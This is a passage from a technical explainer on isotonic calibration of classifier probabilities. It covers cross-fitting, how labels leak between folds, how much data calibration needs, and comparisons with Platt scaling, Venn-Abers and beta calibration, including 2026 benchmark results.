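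In the ten-case example, a new score of 0.74 lies between 0.70, with a fitted value of 1/2, and 0.80, with a fitted value of 1. A step function would return either 1/2 or 1, depending on where it places the jump. Interpolation returns 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.70. This value depends partly on the assumption that the true rate climbs steadily across the gap, because no block has an observed rate of 0.70. With thousands of labels, the gaps are usually so narrow that the choice between a step function and interpolation makes little difference.

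A new score below the lowest or above the highest fitting score usually gets the fitted value at the nearest end, so a score of 0.98 in the example becomes 1. By default, scikit-learn's *IsotonicRegression* returns a missing value instead, unless the user chooses the "clip" option. If the new case and the n fitting cases come from the same population and scores are never tied, the new score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. It therefore falls outside the range with probability 2/(n + 1), which is 18% with ten fitting cases and 0.2% with a thousand.

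The lowest fitted value is usually exactly 0 and the highest exactly 1, because a reasonable classifier usually gives its lowest score to a negative case and its highest to a positive one. Every case that scores below the lowest-scoring positive is negative, so its block starts at 0. That block never merges with a higher-valued one, because no block to its right can have a value below 0. By the same reasoning, every case that scores above the highest-scoring negative gets a fitted value of 1.

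These extreme values can rest on very little evidence. In the example, two negatives produced the 0 and three positives produced the 1. Two cases with a true probability of 0.3 would both be negative 49% of the time, and three cases with a true probability of 0.8 would all be positive 51% of the time.

The consequences can be much larger than the error in the probability. Berta and colleagues warn that a fitted value of 0 can make the log loss on test cases infinite, and an inverse weight is undefined at 0. An analyst can limit the fitted values or pull the block means slightly toward the middle, but then the fitted values in the end blocks no longer equal the observed rates, and the exact identities no longer hold. For example, limiting the ten fitted values to between 0.01 and 0.99 would change their mean from 0.500 to 0.499.

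## Why reusing training data spoils calibration, and how cross-fitting repairs it

Overfitting can happen twice in isotonic calibration, once when the classifier trains and again when PAV fits the map. In the ten-case example, PAV overfitted when it produced a fitted value of 0 from only two negatives. More labels steadily reduce the map's overfitting but may not reduce the classifier's, because a classifier that memorises a thousand training cases can also memorise a million. A map fitted to memorised cases describes a relation between scores and outcomes that new cases will not follow. Cross-fitting solves this problem by scoring each case with a classifier trained without that case's label.

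### A classifier that memorises noise

Suppose that 30% of cases are positive and the features carry no information about which ones. The best possible prediction is 0.3 for every case. An analyst trains a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each case the label of the most similar training case. When the classifier is applied to its own training data, each case is its own nearest neighbour, so all the positives score 1 and all the negatives score 0.

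An isotonic map fitted to these training cases leaves the scores unchanged, and the result looks perfect, with a Brier score of 0 and an AUC of 1. But a new case's score is just the label of an unrelated training case. Only 30% of the new cases that score 1 are positive, the same share as among those that score 0. On new cases, the Brier score is 0.42, twice the 0.21 from always predicting the base rate, and the log loss is infinite.

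The average prediction is still correct, since 30% of new cases score 1, but the predictions lead to wrong decisions about individual cases. A charity that used these probabilities would write only to people with a score of 1, expecting a gift from each, and would ignore the others, who are just as likely to give.

Now suppose the analyst has 1,000 labelled cases and divides them at random into five folds of 200. For each fold, the nearest neighbours come only from the other 800 cases. About 300 cases get an out-of-fold score of 1, and about 90 of these are positive. About 700 get a score of 0, and about 210 of these are positive. Both groups have a positive rate near 0.3, so the map returns about 0.3 for both scores. If the lower-scoring group has the higher rate, PAV merges the two and returns the overall rate for everyone. The corrected probabilities are now right, although the classifier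 still can't distinguish positive cases from negative ones.

Real classifiers rarely memorise their training data completely, but partial memorisation causes an error in the same direction. As scikit-learn's user guide explains, a calibration map fitted to the training cases then gives values closer to 0 and 1 than it should. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana point out that if a model ranks every negative training case below every positive one, the map returns only 0s and 1s.

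Wang, Yu and Ming (2026), in *Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement*, measured the effect of reusing labels in a two-stage system. A tree-based calibrator corrects the scores, and a second step then adjusts them using the labels of similar cases. With 200 labelled cases, the expected calibration error, averaged over 20 runs, was 0.332 when both stages used the same labels, 0.096 when each stage had half of the labels, and 0.076 with five-fold cross-fitting. The reused labels had been used to fit a calibrator rather than the original classifier, but a flexible model at any stage can cause the same problem.

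### Why holding out works

Let f_k be the classifier trained without fold k. Given the data in the other folds, f_k is a fixed function, and the cases in fold k are fresh draws from the population. A held-out case's score and label therefore have the same joint distribution as those of a new case that f_k scores. In symbols, for a case i in fold k,

E[y_i | f_k(x_i) = s, other folds] = m_k(s),

where x_i stands for the case's features and m_k(s) is the share of positives among all new cases that f_k would score at s. The held-out labels thus vary around the curve that the map is meant to recover. For a training case the equation fails, because the score itself depends on y_i. Nothing in the argument depends on how the classifier works, so it covers forests and neural networks as well as nearest neighbours. It does require the cases to be independent of one another.

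The same reasoning protects downstream estimates. Many of them average some quantity a(Z; g) over the data, where Z is everything recorded about a case and g is a nuisance function, such as the propensity score, that the analyst has to estimate on the way. Let d_i be the error that case i contributes because the analyst uses an estimate of g in place of the true function. Chen, Syrgkanis and Austern (2022), in *Debiased Machine Learning without Sample-Splitting for Stable Estimators*, explain what happens when that estimate comes from separate data. The errors d_i are then independent of one another, given the estimate, and their average differs from its expected value by roughly

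√(E[d²]/n).

As the estimate of g improves, E[d²] approaches zero, and this term becomes negligible compared with the ordinary sampling error, which shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. When the estimate comes from the same cases, the d_i are no longer independent, so the formula does not apply. Splitting does not reduce the expected error E[d], which remains as bias unless the estimator reduces it in some other way.

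Earlier theory avoided the problem by requiring the estimated function to belong to a sufficiently simple class, a condition many machine-learning methods do not meet. In *Causal isotonic regression*, Westling, Gilbert and Carone (2018) dropped such a requirement by cross-fitting the nuisance functions when estimating a monotone dose-response curve.

Statisticians split samples for this purpose long before machine learning made the practice common. Chen and colleagues cite a 1982 paper by Peter Bickel for the idea. In 1986 Anton Schick used each part of a sample to compute the nuisance estimate for the other part, so that all the data contributed to the final estimate. Around 2010 Wenjing Zheng and Mark van der Laan combined K-fold splitting with machine-learning estimates of treatment effects. Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues popularised the method and the name "cross-fitting" with their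 2018 paper on double machine learning. John Platt had suggested a similar approach to calibration in 1999, fitting the calibration curve for support vector machines to pooled predictions from three-fold cross-validation.

### The procedure

1. Divide the n labelled cases at random into K folds of roughly equal size. Five and ten are common choices for K.
2. Set one fold aside and train the classifier on all the others.
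3. Score the cases in the fold that was set aside, and keep each score with its label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other fold, training from scratch each time, until every case has one out-of-fold score.
5. Put all n scores and labels in a single list and fit one isotonic map to it with PAV.
6. Apply the map to each case's out-of-fold score to get its corrected probability.

van der Laan, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Stabilized Inverse Probability Weighting via Isotonic Calibration*, use this version for propensity scores. There the procedure can stop at step 6, because the labelled cases are the very ones that need weights.

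Pooling the scores in step 5 assumes that a score means about the same thing in every fold. If one classifier gives 0.4 to the kind of case that the others score at 0.6, a single map will be wrong for both. With five folds, any two classifiers share three quarters of their training data, which keeps them similar. Methods with a lot of randomness in training can still produce classifiers that differ, so it is worth comparing the mean score and the rate of positives in each fold before pooling.

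### Other ways to split the data

The choice of scheme determines how many cases train the classifier and how many labels the map gets. For 1,000 labelled cases and, where there are folds, five of them:

| Scheme | Cases that train each classifier | Labels for each map | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single 80/20 split | 800 | 200 | 1 |
| Pooled out-of-fold scores, one map | 800 | 1,000 | 5 |
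| One map per fold | 800 | 200 | 5 |
| Nested splitting | 640 or 800 | 800 | 30 |
| Out-of-bag scores from a forest | about 632 per tree | 1,000 | 1 |

A single split is the easiest to reason about because the labels used to fit the map had no influence on the classifier. But it wastes data, since only 800 labels train the classifier and only 200 fit the map. In simulations of treatment-effect prediction, van der Laan, Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues found substantially lower error with cross-fitting than with a held-out set (*Causal isotonic calibration for heterogeneous treatment effects*, 2023).

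Pooling the scores from all five folds uses every label for both training and calibration, but scores in different folds are not independent, because each label helps to train four of the five classifiers. For example, suppose each classifier ignores the features and predicts the positive rate in its training data. If 300 of the 1,000 cases are positive and one fold contains 70 of them, that fold gets a score of 230/800, or 28.75%. A fold with only 50 positives gets 250/800, or 31.25%. The folds with the most positives therefore get the lowest scores, and the pooled scores rank the cases slightly backwards. Isotonic regression replaces such a reversal with a constant, and stratified folds prevent it because they all have the same share of positives.

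Fitting a separate calibration map in each fold amounts to making five single splits. Each map is fitted to labels that its own classifier did not train on, but the five classifier-map pairs share data, and each map has only 200 labels.

In nested splitting, the analyst sets one fold aside and runs the whole procedure on the remaining 800 cases. Five inner classifiers, each trained on 640 of those cases, supply the scores used to fit a calibration map, and a sixth classifier trains on all 800. The analyst then applies the sixth classifier and the map to the held-out fold, and repeats everything for the other four folds. A case's label then influences neither the classifier nor the map that produces its probability. This takes 30 training runs in total.

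A random forest can produce held-out scores for every training case without being refitted. Each tree usually trains on a bootstrap sample, drawn at random with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of the cases. A case's out-of-bag score averages only the trees that did not train on it. Because these are little more than a third of the trees, the score is noisier than the one a new case gets from the full forest.

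More folds give each classifier more training data, but they also make the training sets overlap more. *Look everywhere effects in anomaly detection* (2025), a study of searches for unusual signals in data, tested three kinds of classifier on simulated data. For all three, it reports that p-values became less well calibrated as the number of folds rose, and it attributes this to the growing overlap. A p-value pools evidence across the whole search, so the finding is only weak guidance for calibrating the probabilities of individual cases.

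### Predicting new cases: scikit-learn's two modes

Cross-fitting produces K classifiers, each trained on only part of the data, but a new case needs a single prediction. scikit-learn's *CalibratedClassifierCV* offers two ways to get one.

By default, scikit-learn's `CalibratedClassifierCV` fits a separate map for each fold's classifier. To predict a new case, it runs the case through all K pairs of classifier and map and averages the K corrected probabilities. With *ensemble=False*, it pools the out-of-fold scores to fit one map, then retrains the classifier on all the labelled cases and applies the map to its scores. According to scikit-learn's guide, the averaged version should be slightly more accurate because averaging several models reduces noise, but the single version is smaller and faster.

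An average of calibrated forecasts may not be calibrated. For example, suppose three independent weather signals are each equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable to rain. The chance of rain is 0.5, plus 0.15 for each favourable signal and minus 0.15 for each unfavourable one. Three forecasters each see a different signal and forecast 0.65 or 0.35, and all three are perfectly calibrated. When two signals are favourable, the average forecast is 0.55, but it rains on 65% of such days. When all three are favourable, the average is 0.65, but the true chance is 0.95. The average is too cautious because it does not add together the forecasters' separate evidence.

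Van der Laan and colleagues (2023) warn against averaging for this reason and recommend the median. They state a theorem that the median's calibration error is at most K times the sum of the separate errors. The rain example is a counterexample. Each forecaster has no calibration error, so the theorem's bound is zero, but the median forecast is 0.65 whenever at least two signals are favourable, and it rains on 72.5% of those days. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proves a bound on calibration error under cross-fitting, but notes that the result does not cover a single map made by combining maps from separate folds. In practice the fold classifiers are much more alike than these forecasters, so the error from averaging or taking medians should usually be small.

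Averaging also removes the guarantee about ranking, because the classifiers can order two cases differently and the average need not follow any one of them. The ROC results for isotonic calibration therefore do not apply to the average. If a class is so rare that a fold's training part contains no positives, that fold's classifier gives every case a probability of 0, which lowers the average. scikit-learn's *sklearn.calibration.CalibratedClassifierCV* page lists five stratified folds as the default, which makes this unlikely unless positives are very scarce. The same page advises against isotonic calibration with far fewer than 1,000 calibration cases, and in the default mode each map is fitted to only a fifth of the labels.

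The weakness of *ensemble=False* is that, with five folds, it fits the map to scores from classifiers trained on 80% of the data, then applies it to a classifier trained on all of it. If the extra data make the classifier less overconfident, the map will pull its scores too far toward the middle. Using ten folds reduces this mismatch by raising the training share to 90%. The mismatch matters most when the classifier is still improving quickly with more data, which is also when labels are scarce and a pooled map is most attractive.

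Analysts can also use scikit-learn to calibrate a classifier they have already trained. In that case, scikit-learn doesn't split the data and fits the map to all the cases it receives. It cannot check whether the classifier was trained on those cases, so passing in the training data would reproduce the failure in the noise example without any warning.

### Why one map is usually enough

The pooled procedure also reuses data, because each case's label helps to fit the map that corrects its own score. This reuse is much milder, since a non-decreasing function of one variable has little capacity to memorise labels. For 1,000 cases with different scores, an unrestricted function of the score can reproduce any of the 2^1000 possible patterns of labels, while a non-decreasing function can reproduce only the 1,001 patterns in which every negative case scores lower than every positive case.

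The difference is also large in the noise example. If each of the 1,000 cases had a different score, unrelated to its label, an isotonic fit would lower the squared error on its own fitting data from 0.210 to about 0.208 on average, whereas the nearest-neighbour classifier lowered it to 0.

Van der Laan and colleagues (2024) describe the isotonic step as "deliberately not cross-fitted", so that all the data can contribute to it. Fitting a single map also preserves the exact identities of an isotonic fit, such as the average calibrated prediction equaling the average outcome. These would no longer be guaranteed if the map were cross-fitted too.

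### Evidence from small datasets

The drawback of a held-out set is greatest when labels are scarce. Alasalmi, Suutala and colleagues (2020), in *Better Classifier Calibration for Small Data Sets*, compared several ways of choosing the data used to fit the calibration map. Their calibrator was an ensemble of near-isotonic regressions, which penalise decreases in the map instead of forbidding them, so the results are only indirect evidence about plain isotonic calibration.

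One experiment used 200 artificial cases with known probabilities, so squared error could be measured against the true probabilities. Ten-fold cross-validation left 180 cases for training in each round. The held-out version reserved a tenth of these, about 18, to fit the map. The other versions repeatedly split the training data at random, collected the predictions for the held-out parts and fitted the map to those, while the final classifier trained on all 180 cases. One of them also grouped the predictions and used each group's mean score and share of positives.

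| Source of the map's data | Naive Bayes | Support vector machine | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.072 | 0.039 | 0.052 | 0.047 |
| 10% held out | 0.129 | 0.096 | 0.088 | 0.106 |
| Training data reused | 0.082 | 0.064 | 0.092 | 0.053 |
| Repeated splits | 0.071 | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.039 |
| Repeated splits, grouped | 0.072 | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.039 |

Holding out 18 cases made every classifier worse on balance. Reusing the training data did less harm for three of the four, and more only for the random forest, whose trees fit their training cases very closely. Repeated splitting avoided both problems. It reduced the error of the random forest and the neural network by about a fifth, or slightly more for the forest with grouping, and barely changed the other two. Out-of-bag scores worked as well for the forest, with an error of 0.041.

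The results on six real datasets, with 714 to 1,536 cases each, were more mixed. Reusing the training data significantly improved naive Bayes on four of the six, plausibly because naive Bayes estimates only a few simple quantities per feature and so can't memorise much of the data. Reuse tended to hurt the other three classifiers. With grouping, repeated splits improved naive Bayes on all six datasets and the random forest on five, significantly on four of those five. Without grouping, repeated splits made the forest significantly worse on three datasets and better on only one.

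Out-of-bag calibration made the forest significantly worse on four of the six data sets. On a set of mammography records, the log loss was 1.56 without calibration, 10.12 with out-of-bag scores and 0.94 with grouped repeated splits. An average loss of 10 means that some fitted values were extremely close to 0 or 1 and wrong. Using held-out scores avoids fitting the map to scores for examples the classifier was trained on, but the map can still overfit when it has only a few hundred labels.

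### How labels leak between folds

Cross-fitting works only if a case's label cannot reach the classifier by another route, such as a duplicate of the case. Suppose every case in the noise example appears twice, perhaps because someone merged two overlapping databases. A case's copy lands in a different fold about 80% of the time, and the nearest-neighbour classifier then finds it and returns the case's own label. About 86% of cases with an out-of-fold score of 1 are therefore positive (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3). The map assigns 0.86 to that score, but only 30% of new cases with that score will be positive.

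Related cases cause a weaker version of the same leak. Several scans of one patient share features and usually a diagnosis, so a flexible classifier can recognise the patient in a held-out scan and use that to predict the diagnosis. Assigning whole patients to folds prevents this, and is appropriate if the classifier will be used on new patients. If it will be used on further scans of the same patients, random folds are appropriate. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a tutorial on correcting a model's confidence scores, makes a similar distinction. Its test items come in sets from different generators, and random folds put items from the same generator on both sides of every split. The tutorial therefore treats the five-fold result as a check within the existing pool and also holds out an entire set.

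Time order can matter as well. If the classifier will predict next year's fraud from this year's records, random folds let it train on cases later than the ones it scores, so it may score the first cases of a new kind of fraud after already learning from later ones. Training on earlier periods and scoring the next one avoids this, but the earliest period then gets no out-of-fold scores, which leaves fewer labels for fitting the calibration map.

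Labels can also leak through tuning, which is harder to notice. An analyst who chooses features or settings using all the labels, and then divides the data into folds, has already used the held-out labels. With 100 cases and 5,000 features of pure noise, the strongest correlation between a feature and the label will be nearly 0.4 by chance. A classifier that uses this feature will seem to predict the held-out cases, because those cases helped to select the feature. To prevent this, the analyst has to divide the data first, then carry out every step that uses labels separately in each training part.

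Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana are less strict and say that the set reserved for calibration can also be used to choose models and settings. The leak is small when the set is large and there are only a handful of candidates, because choosing among few options gives little opportunity to overfit. A monotone map overfits little for much the same reason. The leak grows with the number of candidates.

### Testing the result on other labels

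Even with out-of-fold scores, the map's calibration error is always zero on the data used to fit it, so an analyst needs other labels to test it. The tutorial's solution is to fit the map on four folds, apply it to the fifth, and repeat this for each fold, so that every case gets a probability from a map fitted without that case's label. This is enough when the classifier is fixed and was trained on other data.

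When the classifier has been cross-fitted too, a small leak remains. If fold 5 is the test fold, the map is fitted to the scores in folds 1 to 4, but every classifier that produced those scores was trained partly on fold 5. Nested splitting removes this leak, and so does a separate test set left untouched until the end. Alasalmi and colleagues kept separate test data in every round of their experiments.

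### Whether stable learners need cross-fitting

Cross-fitting trains each classifier on less data, and some learners may not need it. Chen and colleagues prove that an estimate of a treatment effect can remain valid without splitting the data if the learning method is stable, its predictions are accurate enough, and the estimator is insensitive to small errors in them. A method is stable if replacing one training case changes its predictions by an amount that shrinks faster than 1/√n as the sample size n grows.

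Bagging can make a method stable. It trains many copies of a model on random subsets of m of the n training cases and averages their predictions. Each case appears in only a fraction m/n of the subsets, so it has little influence on the average when m is small. The proof requires m to grow more slowly than √n.

They tested this by estimating a treatment effect in 1,000 simulated samples, using nearest neighbours for the nuisance functions and two folds for cross-fitting. Coverage is the share of samples in which the 95% confidence interval contained the true effect, so it should be 0.95. With 1,000 cases per sample and one background variable, the results were:

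| Nearest-neighbour method | Coverage without cross-fitting | Coverage with cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Single model on all cases | 0 | 0.817 |
| Bagged, about 530 cases per subset | 0.883 | 0.849 |
| Bagged, about 30 cases per subset | 0.946 | 0.922 |

Without bagging or cross-fitting, every case is its own nearest neighbour, so there are no prediction errors to learn from and the estimate is wrong by 0.5 in every sample. With small subsets, the version without cross-fitting did slightly better than the cross-fitted one. But using two folds puts cross-fitting at a disadvantage, because it removes half the training data, while ten folds would remove only a tenth.

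The result concerns an average over all cases. A calibration map is more sensitive, because a fit that depends only on the order of the scores can magnify a small shift. In the noise example, if the nearest-neighbour classifier is bagged with subsets of 30 from 1,000 cases, a training case's own label makes up only 3% of its score. Positives therefore score about 0.03 higher than negatives on average, while the scores vary for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of about 0.055. A map fitted to these training scores would return roughly 0.20 for a score of 0.25 and 0.40 for a score of 0.35, although the true rate is 0.30 at both. With 100,000 cases and subsets of about 280, the distortion would still be about a third as large.

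## How many labels isotonic calibration needs, and how it compares with other methods

Cross-fitting keeps the classifier's overfitting to its training data from distorting the calibration map, but the map can still overfit the labels used to fit it. How much it overfits depends mainly on the number of labels, and when labels are scarce, a less flexible map often does better.

### How fast the error shrinks

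The map's error is the average squared distance between its fitted values and the ideal map, E[Y | s]. For isotonic regression on n labels, Guntuboyina and Sen (2017), in *Nonparametric Shape-restricted Regression*, give the bound

C(σ²V/n)^(2/3) + Cσ² log(en)/n,

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels, V is the difference between the highest and lowest values of the true map, and C is a fixed constant. Unless V is tiny, the (σ²V/n)^(2/3) term dominates, so the error shrinks like n^(−2/3). Up to a constant, that is 0.046 at 100 labels and 0.010 at 1,000. Ten times as many labels cut the error by a factor of only about 4.6.

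The bound assumes that the true map never decreases and that the noise is independent and has equal variance across cases. Binary labels violate the equal-variance assumption because their variance, p(1 − p), depends on p, but this changes only the bound's constant, not its rate.

The error of a two-parameter map, such as a fitted S-shaped curve, shrinks like 1/n if some choice of the parameters gives the true map. Suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are already calibrated, so that any change to them is an error. Large-sample theory then gives an error of about 0.2 × n^(−2/3) for isotonic regression and 0.32/n for a two-parameter logistic curve.

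| Labels | n^(−2/3) | Isotonic error | Two-parameter error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.0004 | 0.00003 |

The two-parameter map loses this advantage if its shape is wrong, because more labels cannot correct the shape. If the best curve it can fit is typically off by 5 percentage points, its squared error never falls below 0.0025, and isotonic regression overtakes it at about 500 labels. If that curve is off by only 2 points, isotonic regression needs about 10,000 labels to overtake it.

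The error of isotonic regression can also shrink faster than n^(−2/3). Guntuboyina and Sen show that it shrinks almost as fast as 1/n if the true map consists of a few flat steps. The error similarly shrinks faster when a model rates cases in whole numbers from 1 to 10, because the map then has at most ten values to estimate.

All of these results assume that the true map never decreases. Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026), in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*, prove a weaker result without that assumption. They first bound the number of different values the fitted map can take. Each value is the fraction of positive labels in a block, so a value of 2/5 needs a block of at least five labels. Few fractions have small denominators, so n labels can produce at most about 0.88 × n^(2/3) different values. The limit is 20 values for 100 labels and 89 for 1,000.

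With so few steps, most cases lie in blocks with a reasonable number of labels. Rossellini and colleagues use this to prove that the expected calibration error on new cases goes to zero for any population with binary labels. The guaranteed rate for n labels is very slow, n^(−1/6) × √(log n), which is still 0.37 at a million labels, but they believe the true rate is usually much better. Platt scaling, the best-known two-parameter method, cannot have such a guarantee because it gives nearly every score its own value, and the rate of positives at each value cannot be determined from any sample without further assumptions. This limits what can be proved about Platt scaling but doesn't show that it works badly.

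### The ends of the score range

The map is least reliable at its two ends, where a few labels determine the value. *Estimating Piecewise Monotone Signals* describes isotonic regression as inconsistent there, meaning that the end values may not approach the truth even as the sample grows. *Bayesian non-parametric ordinal regression under a monotonicity constraint* (2020) calls this the "spiking" problem.

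Isotonic calibration assigns a fitted value of 1 to every positive that scores above the highest-scoring negative. If 90% of the cases near the top of the score range are positive, there are nine such positives on average, whether the sample has 1,000 labels or 100,000. More labels reduce the share of cases affected, but those cases still get 1 instead of 0.9.

The effect on squared error is small, but log loss can become infinite. Suppose the test set is as large as the fitting set. The highest-scoring negative across both sets is equally likely to be in either. If it is in the test set, its corrected probability will usually be 1, which makes the log loss infinite. When the true rate of positives near the top of the score range is 90%, this happens about 45% of the time. If the bottom of the range mirrors the top, the chance of an infinite loss from at least one end is about 70%. Enlarging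 both sets equally doesn't reduce these chances.

Software often replaces a probability of 0 with a tiny positive number to keep the log loss finite. If that number is one in ten million, a single mistake still adds about 16 to the total loss, as much as 23 predictions of 50%.

The simplest repair is to clip the fitted values to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99. But the limits are arbitrary, and a lower limit of 0.01 would be harmful where the true rate is one in a thousand.

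Requiring a minimum number of labels per block instead uses the data to adjust extreme values. *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio* suggests inspecting the lowest and highest blocks and merging them with their neighbours if necessary, or using cross-validation to decide. In the earlier ten-case example, the fitted values were 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1. A minimum of five labels per block would merge the two lowest blocks, giving a value of 1/5, and the two highest, giving 4/5. Unlike clipping, this preserves the exact identities on the fitting data. But a long run of negatives still gets 0, even though fifty negatives in a row are weak evidence of a zero rate, since a true rate of 6% would produce them about 5% of the time.

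A third repair penalizes the difference between the highest and lowest fitted values, which pulls the two ends of the fit closer together. *Estimating Piecewise Monotone Signals* shows that this is equivalent to adding a small amount to the label of the lowest-scoring case and subtracting the same amount from the label of the highest-scoring one. This changes the rates in the end blocks but keeps the overall mean correct.

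Interpolation between blocks smooths the jumps but does nothing about a 0 or 1 at the end.

### Venn-Abers prediction

Venn-Abers prediction addresses the ends of the score range by fitting isotonic regression twice for each new case. The analyst adds the case to the fitting data with a label of 0, fits the map and records the case's fitted value, p₀. The analyst then changes the label to 1, refits and records p₁. The gap between p₀ and p₁ shows how much a single label can change the fitted probability. *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* (Vovk, Petej and Fedorova, 2015) describes an efficient version.

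Suppose a new case in the ten-case example scores 0.98, higher than all the others. With a label of 1, it joins the three positives at the top, and p₁ = 1. With a label of 0, it merges with them, and p₀ = 3/4. A common formula combines the two values into one probability:

p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁) = 1/1.25 = 0.80.

Plain isotonic calibration would have returned 1. In general, if the top block consists of k positives, a new case scoring above them gets (k + 1)/(k + 2), as long as the added negative doesn't merge the top block with the next one. This probability approaches 1 as k grows but never reaches it.

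Vovk and colleagues prove that if the cases are independent draws from one population, whichever of p₀ and p₁ uses the new case's true label is perfectly calibrated, for any sample size. This is because the new case, with its true label, is another member of the sample, and each block's value equals the share of positives in it. But nobody knows the true label in advance, and the guarantee doesn't cover the probability made by combining p₀ and p₁. Manokhin and Grønhaug describe the interval from p₀ to p₁ as guaranteed to contain the true probability, which is a much stronger claim than the theorem supports.

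Vovk and colleagues compute both values in advance for every possible position of the score, so they don't have to refit the map for each new case. Venn-Abers still increased prediction time by an average of 140% in Manokhin and Grønhaug's tests.

### Sigmoids, bins and smoother curves

Platt scaling passes the score through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1:

1/(1 + exp(As + B)).

The analyst chooses A and B to minimise log loss on the labelled cases. Platt designed the method for support vector machines, whose scores can be any real number. If the score is already a probability, it is better to apply the sigmoid to its log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)). The map can then leave calibrated scores unchanged, or halve the log-odds to correct a classifier that counts all its evidence twice. In the earlier spam example, halving the log-odds turns odds of 16 to 1 back into the correct 4 to 1.

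A sigmoid applied directly to probabilities cannot reproduce a straight line, so it distorts scores that are already calibrated. If such scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best-fitting sigmoid changes a score of 0.01 to about 0.07. Berta and colleagues tested both versions in their CalArena benchmark and note that scikit-learn's implementation works on the probabilities directly.

Platt's original method also guards against overfitting. With N₊ positives and N₋ negatives, it replaces the label 1 with (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) and the label 0 with 1/(N₋ + 2). With five positives, for example, the target for a positive is 6/7.

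Beta calibration, which Kull and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds a third parameter so that the curve can bend differently near 0 and near 1. It also leaves scores unchanged if they are already calibrated.

Histogram binning, the method Zadrozny and Elkan used on the charity data, replaces each score with the share of positives in its bin. Splitting 1,000 labels into ten equal bins puts 100 in each, so each bin's share has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. With fifty bins, the standard error can reach 11 points. With fewer bins, quite different scores get the same value. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* requires at least ten items per bin in its code and warns that isotonic regression has no such safeguard.

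Centred isotonic regression starts from the ordinary isotonic fit, places each block's value at the block's mean score and draws straight lines between these points. This removes most ties, but the end values can still be 0 and 1. Spline calibration fits a smooth curve with a penalty on sharp bends. Silva Filho and colleagues also describe a Bayesian version of isotonic regression and ensembles of near-isotonic fits.

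### The learning curves of 2005

The common advice to use isotonic calibration only with about 1,000 labels or more comes from a study by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana. They calibrated the models from their eight problems with separate sets of 32 to 8,192 cases, repeated each experiment ten times, and measured squared error.

Platt scaling beat isotonic regression for all nine kinds of classifier in this part of the study when the calibration set had fewer than about 200 to 1,000 cases. With 1,000 or more cases, isotonic regression was always at least as good. The crossover is close to the 500 labels calculated above for a curve that is off by 5 points, though the real distortions varied by classifier.

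The better method also depended on the shape of the distortion. Platt scaling suited the S-shaped distortions of boosted trees and support vector machines, and it helped even with small calibration sets. With large sets, it performed almost the same as isotonic regression. For naive Bayes, whose reliability diagrams bend the other way, isotonic regression did better once there were enough labels. Part of that advantage may come from applying Platt scaling's sigmoid to the classifier's output instead of its log-odds.

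The calibration cases were extra data, so these curves do not show whether an analyst with a fixed number of labels should use some for calibration instead of training.

### The 2026 benchmarks

CalArena, which Berta and colleagues published in May 2026, is the largest comparison so far. Its binary part covers 832 model-dataset combinations from TabRepo, a collection of predictions by mostly classical models on tabular data. Another 314 come from TabArena, which covers newer tabular models, and 13 come from computer vision. Each method corrects the same saved predictions, so differences in the results come from the calibration map, not the amount of training data.

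The table ranks a selection of methods by their average improvement. There are 20 entries, including the uncalibrated scores, and 1 is best. The three numbers in each cell are for TabRepo, TabArena and vision.

| Method | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Isotonic | 12, 10, 8 | 20, 18, 18 |
| Centred isotonic | 5, 6, 13 | 19, 19, 20 |
| Venn-Abers | 9, 9, 1 | 4, 7, 1 |
| Platt, on log-odds | 6, 2, 2 | 9, 3, 10 |
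| Platt, on probabilities | 13, 14, 16 | 10, 13, 7 |
| Beta | 4, 3, 6 | 8, 2, 6 |
| Spline | 2, 5, 9 | 13, 4, 15 |
| Ten bins with equal counts | 20, 20, 14 | 18, 20, 19 |
| No calibration | 18, 17, 20 | 16, 17, 17 |

Isotonic calibration ranks in the middle on Brier score and near the bottom on log loss, where on average it does worse than no calibration. Berta and colleagues prefer the Brier score because log loss can be infinite, but they do not explain isotonic regression's rank. The results for other methods suggest that the cause is its predictions of exactly 0 and 1. Centred isotonic regression removes the steps but can keep those values, and its log loss is just as poor. Venn-Abers uses isotonic fits but avoids 0 and 1, and it ranks among the best. On the vision data, it lowered the average log loss by 1.15, while plain isotonic regression raised it by 0.23.

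Calibration lowered the Brier score only slightly on tabular data. Isotonic regression lowered it by an average of 0.0023 on TabRepo and 0.0015 on TabArena, while the best method on each lowered it by 0.0036 and 0.0025. The 95% intervals for all four averages include zero. On the vision data, isotonic regression lowered the Brier score by 0.030, and the interval excludes zero.

Ranking the methods by expected calibration error would have been misleading. On TabRepo, grouping predictions into ten bins with equal counts improved that error more than any other method, but it gave the worst Brier score because it discarded so much information about individual cases.

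*Classifier Calibration at Scale*, which Manokhin and Grønhaug published in January 2026, reaches similar conclusions with a different design. They used TabArena's binary tasks with five-fold cross-validation and set aside part of each training set for calibration. Isotonic regression lowered the Brier score by an average of 3.7%, close to the 4.1% for Venn-Abers and 3.9% for beta calibration. But it slightly raised log loss, while Venn-Abers lowered it by 14.2%, beta calibration by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.8%.

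Despite these average gains, isotonic regression improved the Brier score in only 52.5% of cases, and Platt scaling improved log loss in 49.8%. A minority of badly calibrated models therefore accounts for much of the average gain.

### When calibration makes a good model worse

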